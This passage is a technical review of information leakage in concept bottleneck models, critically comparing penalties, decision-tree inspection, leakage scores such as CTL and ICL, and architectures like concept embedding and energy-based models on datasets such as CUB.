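Galliamov and colleagues tested their losses on six families of CBM, by their count. These include hard and soft CBMs with joint or independent training, the autoregressive CBM, ProbCBM, and IntCEM, which represents each concept as a list of numbers and is trained with simulated corrections. They used the CUB, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) and aPY datasets, the last of which contains photographs in 32 classes. All the main experiments used β = 0.5.

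The researchers measured leakage with the full concept list and after removing either a random half or the half that carried the most information about the label. Removing concepts lets a model gain more from leaking. The table shows results on CUB for ordinary models and for the bound version of the penalty. The estimator version gave similar results. Lower impurity scores are better.

| Model | Label accuracy (%) | Oracle score | Niche score | Oracle score, most informative half removed |
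|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, joint | 65.0 → 65.4 | 4.31 → 2.59 | 65.03 → 60.02 | 15.71 → 12.67 |
| Hard, independent | 64.4 → 68.9 | 3.77 → 3.58 | 65.15 → 64.95 | 14.27 → 14.01 |
| Soft, joint | 70.8 → 72.7 | 4.69 → 2.01 | 66.25 → 62.32 | 16.29 → 13.26 |
| ProbCBM | 71.8 → 74.1 | 4.30 → 2.43 | 64.22 → 60.29 | 16.01 → 13.04 |
| IntCEM | 75.9 → 77.8 | 8.74 → 6.15 | 75.41 → 69.96 | 20.85 → 17.22 |
| Autoregressive | 76.1 → 77.7 | 3.90 → 2.84 | 62.30 → 59.84 | 14.16 → 10.96 |

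Galliamov and colleagues attribute the better label accuracy to reduced leakage, but the hard independent CBM does not fit this explanation. Its label accuracy on CUB rose by 4.5 points, the largest gain, while its Oracle score fell by only 0.19, well within the reported spread of about ±0.6 to ±0.8. Its concept accuracy did not improve either. The paper also lists the accuracy of this same penalised model as 68.9% in one table and 68.3% in another, both with a spread of 0.000 over five runs, so the true variation between runs must be larger than reported.

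The penalty also helped least when informative concepts were missing, which is when a model has the most to gain from leakage. For the soft joint CBM, it cut the Oracle score by 57% with the full concept list but by only 19% after the most informative half was removed. The penalised model with half the concepts scored 13.26, almost three times the score of the ordinary model with all of them. This fits the calculation that the benefit of leaking can still outweigh the penalty at β = 0.5.

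On AwA2, label accuracy barely changed. On aPY, the accuracy of the soft joint CBM rose from 79.7% to 85.0% with the bound version and 86.0% with the estimator version, close to the 86.6% of a network without concepts. The penalised IntCEM reached up to 87.7%, but the ordinary IntCEM, at 86.9%, was already more accurate than the network without concepts.

### Problems with the comparison

The Oracle and Niche scores of the ordinary soft joint CBM on CUB are 4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already published the same four numbers for their clean representation of five synthetic concepts. The match is very unlikely to be due to chance and suggests a copying error. If so, the reported fall from 4.69 to about 2.0 has no measured starting point.

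The results on CUB, AwA2 and aPY cannot count as three independent confirmations until someone repeats the measurements. The ordinary autoregressive CBM and the ordinary ProbCBM have the same leakage scores on AwA2 as on CUB in every column. The average scores on aPY are all within about 0.1 of those on AwA2, even though the two datasets have different images, classes and concepts.

Most of the ordinary models' accuracies also come from earlier papers. Galliamov and colleagues say their own reruns agreed with the published values to within one standard deviation. The figures for the soft joint CBM, ProbCBM and IntCEM match those in *Probabilistic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2023), but that paper reports the IntCEM figure for an earlier model without practice corrections. Galliamov and colleagues also trained an ordinary IntCEM themselves, using the image network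 from their main experiments. It reached 76.2%, which reduces the penalty's gain from 1.9 points to 1.6.

These accuracies are lower than those Havasi and colleagues reported because the training differed. Kim and colleagues altered their training images less than earlier researchers had, to avoid hiding or distorting the labelled attributes. Galliamov and colleagues also trained their standard CBMs for only 100 epochs. Longer training improved accuracy far more than the penalty did. After 1,000 epochs, the standard soft joint CBM reached 79.5% and the penalised versions reached 80.6% and 81.0%.

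The Oracle score is hard to interpret on CUB. Because of the majority vote, a model that recognised the species and looked up its attributes would score a perfect 0. A penalised model could therefore have a lower score because it is better at recognising species, without relying more on the wings or beaks in the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) similarly points out that neither score measures whether a concept predictor uses the right part of the input.

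Saralajew and colleagues found that the voted labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. They argue that a concept accuracy far above that, such as the 96% in these experiments, is possible only if the model infers attributes from the species. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from small differences in accuracy on CUB.

### Interventions and corrupted concepts

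Galliamov and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with true ones, one group at a time in random order. They report that label accuracy rose steadily for penalised models but dipped partway through for the ordinary soft joint CBM. Hard CBMs started lower and needed many corrections to catch up. A steady rise is better evidence against leakage than higher accuracy before any corrections, because corrections tend to erase a leaked signal.

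Galliamov and colleagues then replaced some of CUB's 112 concepts with random noise and repeated the corrections. They measured label accuracy averaged over all numbers of corrected groups. With no noise concepts, the ordinary soft joint CBM scored 54.4% and the bound version 65.6%. With 32, they scored 46.1% and 52.9%. With 64, the ordinary model was slightly ahead, at 32.1% to the bound version's 30.5%. Galliamov and colleagues suggest that the measure's sensitivity to noise concepts could help people choose the better of two concept lists.

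However, the average accuracy for the intact list cannot be 65.6% if accuracy starts at 72.7% and never falls as corrections accumulate. Either the experiment used a less accurate model than the main one, or one of the results is wrong.

A second measure, the average gain per corrected group, is a poor guide to concept quality. For the bound version, it was highest when 64 noise concepts made up more than half of the concept list.

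### Whether the penalty compressed the concepts

Galliamov and colleagues estimated the mutual information between the parts of each model throughout training. On a plot called an information plane, they compared how much information the concept values contained about the input, I(X; C), with how much they contained about the label, I(C; Y). They expected the penalty to lower I(X; C) and raise I(C; Y).

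IntCEM behaved roughly as expected, and the results for the autoregressive model were noisy. In the soft joint CBM, the penalised versions carried more information about the input than the ordinary model, although the penalty was designed to reduce that information. This model also had the largest reported fall in the Oracle score.

The researchers' explanation is that ordinary CBMs compress so much that they discard features that matter for the task, while the penalised ones drop only noise. This is possible, but task leakage would look the same on the information plane, because it also adds information about both the input and the label. Telling the two apart requires a measure that takes the true concepts into account, such as that of Makonnen and colleagues, and the paper does not report one.

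The search for the best β does little to support the explanation either. Galliamov and colleagues tried six values from 0.1 to 0.9 with the soft joint CBM, called the results inconclusive and chose 0.5. Label accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.2% and 72.9%. If the penalty caused the improvement, making it nine times as strong should have had a clearer effect.

The noise in the concept scores may account for some of the improvement, since adding noise during training often helps networks generalise. Training a model with the noise but without the penalty would test this, but the search over β did not include such a model. The search also measured only accuracy, so it doesn't show how leakage changes with the strength of the penalty.

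### The argument that the penalty improves generalisation

The paper's appendix offers a theoretical reason to expect better predictions on new data. It uses PAC-Bayes theory, which limits a model's expected loss on new data to its training loss plus a term for complexity. Complexity here is the KL divergence between the distribution of network weights after training and a distribution chosen beforehand. Galliamov and colleagues argue that their penalty reduces this divergence enough to outweigh a small increase in training loss. The improvement in the limit is

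Δ = (reduction in divergence) · (1 / (2√(2NA)) − β)

where N is the number of training images and A is the ordinary CBM's divergence plus log(2√N/δ). The limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The improvement is positive only if β is smaller than 1 / (2√(2NA)). In these experiments, CUB has N = 4,796 training images. Even if the divergence were zero and δ were 1, which would make the guarantee worthless, A would be about 4.9 and β would have to be below about 0.0023. A real network's divergence would make this threshold much lower. The experiments used β = 0.5, more than 200 times the threshold, so the theorem predicts no benefit for any of the trained models.

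The proof also assumes without justification that a model that minimises I(X; C) minimises the information in the network's weights, which an earlier result gives as an upper limit on I(X; C). Lowering a quantity does not necessarily lower its upper limit. Even a sound version of the theorem would concern prediction errors on new data, which a leaking model can also keep low.

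## Detecting the leaked signal and suppressing it

An information-bottleneck penalty applies equally to every concept, whether or not it leaks. Other researchers first estimate where or how much a model leaks, then act on the estimate by confining soft concepts to part of the label predictor, restricting which concepts can support a decision, adding a leakage score to the training loss, or discarding small concept values.

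### Decision trees that locate the leak

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Ragkousis and Parbhoo, uses a decision tree as the label predictor. A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether a bird has black wings, and each series of answers ends in a leaf with a label. The method has three steps:

1. Train the concept predictor and a first tree separately on the true concepts. The first tree's questions therefore use only hard concepts.
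2. Try to grow another tree from each leaf. It receives the predicted probabilities of the concepts that the path to the leaf has already asked about, and 0s and 1s for the rest. A calibration step first adjusts the probabilities to match actual frequencies.
3. Attach the new trees to the first one and measure how much each added question reveals about the label.

Both trees have the same minimum number of training examples per leaf. The first tree has already made the useful splits that hard concepts allow under this minimum, so a further split should depend on a probability.

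The following example has invented figures but follows a case from the paper. A training set has 20 sparrows, 20 red-bellied woodpeckers and 20 red-headed woodpeckers, and the only concept is "solid breast pattern". By majority vote, it is false for sparrows and true for both woodpeckers. The finished tree looks like this:

- Solid breast pattern is false: 20 sparrows.
- Solid breast pattern is true: 20 red-bellied and 20 red-headed woodpeckers.
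  - Its probability is below 0.7: 18 red-bellied and 2 red-headed.
  - Its probability is 0.7 or more: 2 red-bellied and 18 red-headed.

Before the added question, the entropy of a woodpecker's species is one bit. The question reduces it to 0.47 bits in each group, and the 0.53-bit reduction is the estimate of leakage. Accuracy rises from 67% to 93%. The sparrow leaf is unchanged, so a reader can see that leakage affects only the woodpeckers.

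In the real case, the concept predictor was less than 70% confident that red-bellied woodpeckers have a solid breast pattern. After looking at the photographs, Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that the orange dots on many of these birds lower its confidence, whereas red-headed woodpeckers have plain white breasts. If so, the leaked information is a visible detail of the breast that the majority vote had removed from the labels.

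Tests of the method used CUB with 45 of the 112 concepts, handwritten digits with concepts such as thickness and slant, and hospital records with concepts for organ failure. The table gives label accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Hard tree | Hard tree with soft extensions | Soft concepts throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 47.20 | 49.62 | 48.42 |
| CUB | 46.51 | 47.39 | 55.59 |
| Hospital records | 81.65 | 82.05 | 83.05 |

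Using soft concepts only at the ends of the paths, rather than throughout, lowered performance by eight points on CUB and one point on the hospital records. On CUB, the soft tree scored nine points higher than the hard tree, and the extensions recovered less than one of those points. The method therefore limits leakage mostly by withholding soft concepts, and a user who wants no leakage can use the hard tree alone.

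A variant takes the probabilities from a jointly trained CBM. On a set of three digits, the first tree had 15 paths. Probabilities from separate training extended three of these paths, with gains of at most 0.23 bits per question, while those from joint training extended six, with gains of up to 0.97 bits. Both maximum gains occurred in the same leaf, where accuracy rose from 44.9% to 57.7% with the separate probabilities and to 80.7% with the joint ones.

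The estimate can be too high because it counts only the concepts on the path, not the whole list. In the hospital data, with at least 150 patients per leaf, the method found a leak in the probability of moderate kidney trouble. When the researchers lowered the minimum to 70, the first tree could split the same patients by a listed concept, cardiovascular state, and the leak disappeared. With a minimum of 30, the method found two new leaks, in which strong confidence that a patient's kidneys were in severe condition went with a better chance of survival. The researchers take this as a sign of noisy concept labels.

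The estimate can also be too low. In the example of cats and dogs, "fur" and "tail" are true for every animal, so the first tree splits on neither. The second tree then receives neither probability, and the estimate is zero even if the two probabilities identify the animal perfectly. The leak remains in the concept predictor's output, although the prediction doesn't use it.

### Contributions from irrelevant concepts

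*Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin, 2025) describes leakage as irrelevant information supporting a decision, and measures it with a metric called Irrelevant Concept Contribution (ICC). In a linear label predictor, a concept's contribution to a class is its value multiplied by its weight for that class. For example, "webbed feet" is irrelevant to "crow", so if it raises the score for that class, an irrelevant concept is supporting the prediction.

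The corresponding remedy is to let only relevant concepts with positive contributions support a decision. Schoen and colleagues report that image classifiers can reach state-of-the-art accuracy on common datasets under this restriction, so it need not lower accuracy much. They call ICC the first metric that directly quantifies leakage in CBMs, although GlanceNets had a leakage score in 2022 and the tree method had one in 2024.

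Relevance is a different criterion from the one used here, since the value of an irrelevant concept need not carry any surplus information.

A model can also leak through relevant concepts alone. Suppose a label predictor computes the score for "cat" as 100 times the value of "fur", and the score for "dog" as 100 times the value of "tail". A cat with a "fur" value of 0.99 and a "tail" value of 0.97 gets scores of 99 and 97, which a softmax turns into an 88% probability of "cat". A dog with the values reversed gets an 88% probability of "dog". The label depends entirely on the leak, but a measure of irrelevant contributions would probably not detect it, because both concepts are relevant to both animals and every contribution is positive.

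### A leakage score in the training loss

In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) train a model directly to lower its leakage score. The model, f-CBM, can take both text and images as input. In their main example, it sorts news articles with pictures into sports, music, food and technology, using 195 concepts such as "athletic performance".

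In an ordinary jointly trained CBM, the concepts that the model predicted poorly leaked more information about the label, and task leakage and inter-concept leakage tended to occur together. Early in f-CBM's training, the values for "athletic performance" were higher for sports, as they should be, but they also differed clearly between food, music and technology. Later, as concept errors fell and the leakage penalty took effect, the values for those three became nearly the same.

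Parisini and colleagues found that leakage can also come from a label predictor that is too simple for the task. If a class depends nonlinearly on a concept, joint training can compensate for a linear predictor by distorting the concept's value.

The penalty uses the task leakage score of Parisini and colleagues, which for concept i is

(I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)) / H(Y)

or zero if this is negative. Programs often estimate mutual information by sorting values into bins, but a small change in a value usually leaves it in the same bin, so training gets no slope to follow. Moreau and colleagues instead place a small bell curve on each example's value and add the curves up. This gives one smooth distribution for all examples and one for each class. If the class distributions match the overall one, the value reveals nothing about the label.

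The loss squares the raw score, without setting negative values to zero, so it penalises missing information as well as surplus information. The drawback is that the model can make up for missing concept information with leaked information. Suppose the true concept "black wings" gives 0.30 bits about the species, but a poorly learned value keeps only 0.20. The model can bring the penalty to zero by adding 0.10 bits of species information from the beak, because the penalty limits only the amount of label information in a value, and only the concept loss constrains where that information comes from.

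To balance concept detection against leakage, the training program uses running averages to rescale the concept loss and the leakage penalty to about the size of the label loss. The leakage penalty therefore keeps its influence as it shrinks. The penalty's weight rises gradually from 0 to 1 so that the model can learn the concepts first.

F-CBM also replaces the linear label predictor with one layer of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a curve instead of a single weight for each pair of concept and class. A reader can still plot these curves to see how each concept affects each class.

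On the news data, the penalty lowered average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075 and accuracy from 98.18% to 97.97%. The KAN layer halved the concept error and lowered task leakage from 0.208 to 0.145. Each figure appears to be an average over models with and without the other change, since both pairs of leakage figures have the same mean. If so, and if the model with both changes has the task leakage of 0.005 reported in the main results, the KAN layer without the penalty must have had leakage of about 0.285, slightly more than the linear layer's 0.27. The KAN layer would then reduce leakage only when combined with the penalty.

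The main results include those for an independently trained CBM and for CT-CBM, which trains with a side channel and then removes it. The features came from a small and a large version of CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions.

| Dataset and CLIP version | Model | Label accuracy (%) | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, small | Independent | 97.3 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
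| News, small | CT-CBM | 98.3 | 0.377 | 0.136 |
| News, small | f-CBM | 97.7 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| CUB, small | Independent | 66.2 | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| CUB, small | CT-CBM | 70.2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |
| CUB, small | f-CBM | 79.3 | 0.026 | 0.006 |
| CUB, large | Independent | 72.3 | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| CUB, large | CT-CBM | 77.8 | 0.065 | 0.012 |
| CUB, large | f-CBM | 85.3 | 0.045 | 0.010 |

Compared with a network without concepts, f-CBM lost less than one point of accuracy on the news data and 12 points on CUB with the small version of CLIP. The paper concludes that f-CBM consistently has the lowest leakage, but on CUB with the large version its task leakage was almost twice that of the independent CBM. The CUB test was also unusual in that it covered only 15 species and the researchers generated the accompanying text from each bird's attributes, so the input described the concepts in words.

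Some of the paper's figures need checking. It lists the same four results for the independent CBM on the news data and on DBpedia, a text dataset, which suggests a copying error. It also reports that adding the penalty and the KAN layer to CT-CBM raised accuracy on DBpedia by 8.7%, although CT-CBM's accuracy there is already 99.3% in the main results.

A more basic limitation is that the "true" concept values can themselves be inaccurate. For the news articles, a language model proposed the concepts, and other networks scored how similar each text and picture was to each concept's name. If food articles get systematically higher scores for "athletic performance" than technology articles, this difference counts as part of the true concept, so the leakage score subtracts it and f-CBM can reproduce it without penalty.

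### Gender information in activity recognition

Leakage can make a model unfair as well as misleading. In *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers that identify the activity in a photograph. They used 20,792 photographs of people from the ImSitu dataset, labelled with 200 activities such as "frying". They generated up to 1,976 concepts with the language model GPT-3, most of them objects and places, and used CLIP to score how well each photograph matched each concept. A model that predicts from such concepts should have little access to a person's gender.

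Bias amplification estimates how much a model exaggerates the link between gender and activity. It compares how well two sets of activity labels reveal a person's gender. One set is the model's predictions, and the other is the true labels with some changed at random until they are only as accurate as the model. The difference is the bias amplification score. An ordinary CBM scored 8.19%, hardly better than the 8.68% of a network without concepts.

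One photograph of frying shows how the information may leak. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts such as "a stove" and "a kitchen". But 332 concepts contributed in all, and the 307 smallest contributions together were about as large as the top eight. With only the top 25 concepts, the model predicted "cooking" instead of "frying", so a reader who looked only at the main concepts would miss what decided the prediction.

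Tong and colleagues used a top-k filter, which keeps the k highest concept values for each photograph and sets the others to zero. With k = 30, accuracy was 37.5%, compared with about 12% for a CBM that reached a similar number of contributions by forcing most weights to zero. Grouping similar values into steps of half a standard deviation helped a little more when k was large.

The filter cannot block all leakage, because the choice of concepts also carries information. There are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 concepts out of 1,000, and two different choices are enough to encode a binary gender label.

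The researchers also tried removing the concepts most closely associated with gender. A classifier trained to predict gender from the concept values relied on "a necktie" and "a blouse", but also on "clay" and "a mat". When the researchers removed these concepts and retrained the label predictor, bias amplification did not fall. They suspect that the new weights picked up gender from other concepts, which would mean the leakage had moved within the concept layer. Setting the concepts to zero without retraining lowered bias amplification by 0.3 to 0.5 points and accuracy by about 0.6 points.

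Adversarial debiasing worked better. A second network, the adversary, learns to predict gender from the model's output, while the label predictor learns to name the activity and make the adversary fail. Unlike the top-k filter, this method requires gender labels.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bias amplification (%) | Accuracy after debiasing (%) | Bias amplification after debiasing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
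| No concepts | 44.10 | 8.68 | 42.83 | 7.21 |
| Ordinary CBM | 41.51 | 8.19 | 40.06 | 6.87 |
| CBM with top-k filter | 43.35 | 7.84 | 42.69 | 6.29 |

The paper reports a 28% reduction for the best model relative to the network without concepts. Relative to the ordinary CBM, the reduction is 23% and accuracy is about one point higher.

None of these steps changes CLIP's concept scores, so any gender information in them remains. Bias amplification also isn't a direct measure of leakage. A correctly detected necktie correlates with gender, and a model can exaggerate that link even if its concept values contain no extra information. A model could also leak a lot about a photograph's background without affecting its bias amplification score.

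### Training on the measure used for testing

If a method works by lowering a leakage score, a drop in that score is weak evidence that the leak is gone. Training may have removed the leaked information or left it in a form the score does not detect. A second measure, not used to train or design the method, helps distinguish the two cases.

| Work | What the method lowers or restricts | Other evidence about leakage |
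|---|---|---|
| Ragkousis and Parbhoo | Use of soft concepts, measured by information gain | None |
| Schoen and colleagues | Contributions from irrelevant concepts | Label accuracy, which does not measure leakage |
| Moreau and colleagues | Task leakage of single concepts | Inter-concept leakage on all datasets, and interventions on one |
| Tong and colleagues | Gender information in the predicted activities | None |

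Ragkousis and Parbhoo write that their mixed models leak less than soft ones, but they calculate leakage only for their own models. They also measure how often an explanation matches the prediction, but every decision tree scores 100%, including one that uses soft concepts throughout.

The inter-concept score in the f-CBM experiments is only partly independent evidence, since the researchers chose their penalty because the two kinds of leakage tend to rise and fall together. The interventions are better evidence. On the news data, f-CBM was the only model whose accuracy kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts, while CT-CBM got worse. But f-CBM started at about 98%, so it had little room to improve.

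Both scores used for f-CBM can also miss leakage spread across many concepts. Suppose a model has 195 concepts and two equally common classes, and the true concepts carry no information about the class. If each concept value leaks 0.005 bits about the class, average task leakage is 0.005, the same as f-CBM's score on the news data. If the noise in each value is independent and normally distributed, inter-concept leakage is practically zero. Yet a linear label predictor that adds up all the values can predict the class with about 88% accuracy, compared with 50% from the true concepts. The score of Debole and colleagues would detect this leakage because it gives a classifier many concept values at once.

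A low leakage score can also mean that the label does not come from the concept values, as with the energy-based CBM in *Measuring What Matters*. Saralajew and colleagues found a similar case in a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a list of numbers as well as a score. The model named 76.9% of CUB species correctly, while a linear classifier reached 69.7% from the model's soft concept scores and 69.5% from rounded ones. A test that compares soft scores with hard ones would therefore find almost no leakage, even though accuracy from the scores alone was about seven points below the full model's. Most of the missing information was in the lists of numbers.

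Interventions can mislead in the same way if they are part of training. Verghese and colleagues tested a full-correction loss that left a harmful step in most sequences of partial corrections and raised the squared error of the concept predictions from 0.141 to 0.156. A test with every concept corrected cannot show this increase in error, because the corrections overwrite the predictions.

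## Several architectures compared on the same leakage measures

In most of the tests described so far, researchers evaluated their own method, often with a measure that suits it. Other studies apply the same measures to several existing architectures. Some use two scores from a 2026 paper by Parisini and colleagues in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

### The two scores

The concept-task leakage score (CTL), which the f-CBM penalty builds on, measures how much more information a concept's value gives about the label than the true concept does. This difference is divided by the label's entropy, and negative results are set to zero.

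The inter-concept leakage score (ICL) measures how much more strongly two concept values depend on each other than the two true concepts do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)·H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)·H(Cⱼ)))

Both run from 0 to 1, and a model's overall score is the average over its concepts or pairs of concepts.

Suppose half the birds in a dataset are crows and half are ravens. The concepts are "facing left" and "perched", and each is true half the time, independently of the species and the other concept. For "facing left", the model outputs 0.99 or 0.97 when the concept is true and 0.03 or 0.01 when it is false. In each pair, the higher number indicates a crow, and this is correct 90% of the time. The outputs for "perched" encode the species in the same way, with independent errors.

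- CTL: a code that is right 90% of the time gives 0.53 bits about the species. The true concept gives none, and the species has an entropy of one bit, so the score is 0.53.
- ICL: the two codes agree 82% of the time, so the two values share 0.32 bits. Each value has four equally common levels, or two bits of entropy, so the score is 0.32/2 = 0.16.

In this example, the value for "facing left" gives no information about whether the bird is perched, so there is no inter-concept leakage by Espinosa Zarlenga's condition. ICL is still above zero because it compares two model values, and both contain the species. One leak can therefore raise both scores, which may partly explain why Moreau and colleagues found that they tend to rise together.

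Parisini and colleagues conclude that one model leaks more than another if both of its scores are clearly higher, or if one is clearly higher and the other is about the same. They draw no conclusion if one score is clearly higher and the other is clearly lower.

### Do the scores predict how models respond to corrections?

To test the leakage measures, Parisini and colleagues compared pairs of models with almost identical accuracy. In one pair, both models got about 99% of concepts and labels right, but one passed probabilities to its label predictor and the other passed raw scores. With every concept corrected, the first model was as accurate as a label predictor trained on the true concepts, while the second was 30 percentage points less accurate. CTL and ICL distinguished the two models in this pair and in two others. The Oracle Impurity Score varied too much between repeated measurements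 to do so.

Independently trained hard CBMs scored close to zero on both measures, as they should, but their Oracle scores were similar to those of leaking models.

The researchers then trained many soft CBMs on each dataset and correlated the scores with the shortfall after full correction. The first six rows below are for synthetic datasets. The last dataset contains photographs of skin lesions, which the models classify as benign or malignant.

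| Dataset | CTL | ICL | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problem, weakly related concepts | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Toy problem, strongly related concepts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| dSprites, independent concepts | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, related concepts | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Shapes3D, independent concepts | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Shapes3D, related concepts | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| CUB | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
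| Skin lesions | 0.49 | 0.41 | −0.06 |

CTL systematically outperforms the Oracle score. Parisini and colleagues write that ICL does too, but the Oracle score did slightly better than ICL on three of the eight datasets. On the skin lesions, CTL's correlation of 0.49 means that it accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in how models respond to corrections.

Small differences in the scores are therefore weak evidence. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) trains groups of CBMs to differ in their concept predictions and uses the scores to check that this does not increase leakage. On animal photographs, average CTL was 0.157, compared with 0.184 for the baseline. *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found no material difference in CTL between its models for diagnosing a severe lung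 condition.

### Design choices that raise or lower leakage

Parisini and colleagues used the scores to study four design choices. The first was λ, the weight of the concept loss. Raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. At values of about 10 or more, models sometimes failed to learn the label, and on Shapes3D leakage rose again.

That minimum was higher on every dataset when the concept values were raw scores rather than probabilities, and raising λ helped less with raw scores. The researchers' explanation is that a raw score can carry more information than a yes/no concept needs, and the model uses the extra capacity to encode information about the label.

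Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The remaining true concepts allowed between 66% and 84% label accuracy, depending on the dataset. With a low λ, the models were still about as accurate as with the full list, so leakage had made up for almost all of the missing information.

When a linear label predictor was too simple for the task, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons, and a high λ generally did not prevent the increase.

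The leakage scores do not distinguish an incomplete concept list from an overly simple label predictor. To tell them apart, Parisini and colleagues recommend training several label predictors on the true concepts before building the CBM, starting with a linear one. If a more flexible predictor succeeds where the linear one fails, the concept list is adequate. If none succeeds, the list is probably incomplete, and they advise against using a concept-based model unless more concepts are available.

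### Concept embedding models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, gave each concept more room on purpose. They wanted to keep accuracy high when the concept list is incomplete. For each concept, a concept embedding model computes two vectors from the image, one for "present" and one for "absent". It also predicts the probability p that the concept is present, and passes on the mixture

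p · (present vector) + (1 − p) · (absent vector)

If the vectors for "fur" are (2, 5) and (−1, 0) and p is 0.9, the label predictor receives (1.7, 4.5). When someone confirms that the animal has fur, p becomes 1 and the label predictor receives (2, 5).

A concept embedding model computes both of a concept's vectors from the image, so the "present" vector for "fur" can differ between a cat and a dog. Confirming "fur" in an ordinary soft CBM erases any information about the species encoded in that concept's value, but in a concept embedding model this information remains after the correction. A concept embedding model can therefore respond well to corrections while leaking heavily, and Parisini and colleagues found models that did.

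Training can add to this effect. The program randomly replaces p with the true value so that the model gets used to corrections. When it does, the label loss adjusts only the vector that matches the concept's true state. On the toy problem and CUB, Parisini and colleagues found that these matching vectors contained more information about the label than the others did, which they call alignment leakage. A correction switches to the matching vector, so accuracy can rise partly because of this extra information. The effect did not appear on the other three datasets.

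The original measure of concept quality would not detect such leaks. It groups images with similar vectors for a concept and checks whether the images in each group have the same true value for that concept. Because CUB's concept labels are set by majority vote within each species, vectors that encoded only the species could score well on this measure for every concept.

CTL and ICL do not transfer directly to vectors. The error in a mutual information estimate depends on the number of dimensions, so subtracting an estimate for a yes/no concept from one for a 16-dimensional vector would be misleading. Parisini and colleagues compared how much information the vectors carried in different models, without subtracting what the true concepts convey. Label accuracy rose with the vectors' information about the label but had no clear relation to concept accuracy.

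As Parisini and colleagues strengthened concept supervision, CTL and ICL computed on the concept probabilities fell, while the vectors carried more information about other concepts. The researchers conclude that the leak moved from the probabilities into the vectors. Some of the increase may be legitimate where concepts are correlated. But the label predictor receives the vectors, so low scores on the probabilities are weak evidence about what it uses.

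### Four architectures on synthetic robots

*Measuring What Matters* compares four architectures on images of fictional robots called Glorps and Drents. A program draws each robot from a known list of body parts, and a known rule gives the probability that it is a Glorp. For example, round heads, antennae and closed mouths make a Glorp more likely, and pointed feet affect the probability most.

In the version used for the leakage scores, the models had 12 concepts, chosen to imitate what people would list after seeing a limited sample. The robots' feet come in ten shapes, but only six appear in the training images, and each of those six has its own concept. For the 40% of test robots with other foot shapes, every foot concept is false, so the ground-truth concepts do not show whether the feet are pointed.

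The CBM and the concept embedding model work as described above. The probabilistic CBM (ProbCBM) samples a vector for each concept. Correcting a concept replaces its vector with a fixed one for "present" or "absent", which erases information about the image. The fourth model, an energy-based CBM, is described below.

The leakage scores come from a single run, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs. The last column shows accuracy after the researchers corrected all the concepts of the robots whose predicted label seemed likely to change.

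| Model | CTL | ICL | Label accuracy (%) | Label accuracy after corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 77.6 | 85.7 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | 85.8 | 87.6 |
| Probabilistic CBM | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | 74.0 | 84.3 |

The probabilistic CBM and the concept embedding model both had CTL scores about twice as high as the CBM's, which fits the finding that concept values leak more when they can hold more information. The probabilistic CBM scored slightly higher than the concept embedding model, but the difference is too small to show from one run that it leaks more.

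A second experiment tested whether the models used the surplus information. The researchers intervened on each model using its own concept predictions, rounded to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts a model predicts as present, so any loss of accuracy must come from losing other information the label predictor was using. Among the robots they intervened on, accuracy fell by 18.0 points for the concept embedding model, 17.7 for the probabilistic CBM and 6.0 for the energy-based CBM, and did not change for the CBM.

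The CBM's label predictor was trained on true concept labels of 0 or 1. The CBM's CTL of 0.0523 therefore measures withheld information, meaning information that was present in the concept predictor's output but had no measurable effect on the label.

Information can also reach the label predictor but have little effect. A probe on the concept embedding model's vectors was at least 99% accurate at detecting whether an unfamiliar foot was pointed. But the label predictor made little use of this information, because it had learned to extract foot shape only from the vectors of familiar feet.

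### The energy-based model's low score

Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, wanted corrections to spread to related concepts, so that correcting "yellow breast" would also help with "yellow belly". Their model has three networks, each of which outputs a number called an energy. A low energy means a good fit:

- The class network rates how well a label fits the image.
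- The concept network rates how well each concept value fits the image.
- The global network rates how well the concepts and the label fit each other.

To make a prediction, the program searches for the concepts and the label that together give the lowest weighted sum of the three energies. The class network is a direct path from the image to the label.

The weights determine how much this path affects the prediction. In *Measuring What Matters*, the class and concept networks have a weight of 1 and the global network has a weight of 0.01. Suppose the class network favours "Glorp" by 2 units of energy and the global network, given the robot's concepts, favours "Drent" by 10. After weighting, the concepts contribute only 0.1, so the model predicts "Glorp" even though the displayed concepts would point to "Drent".

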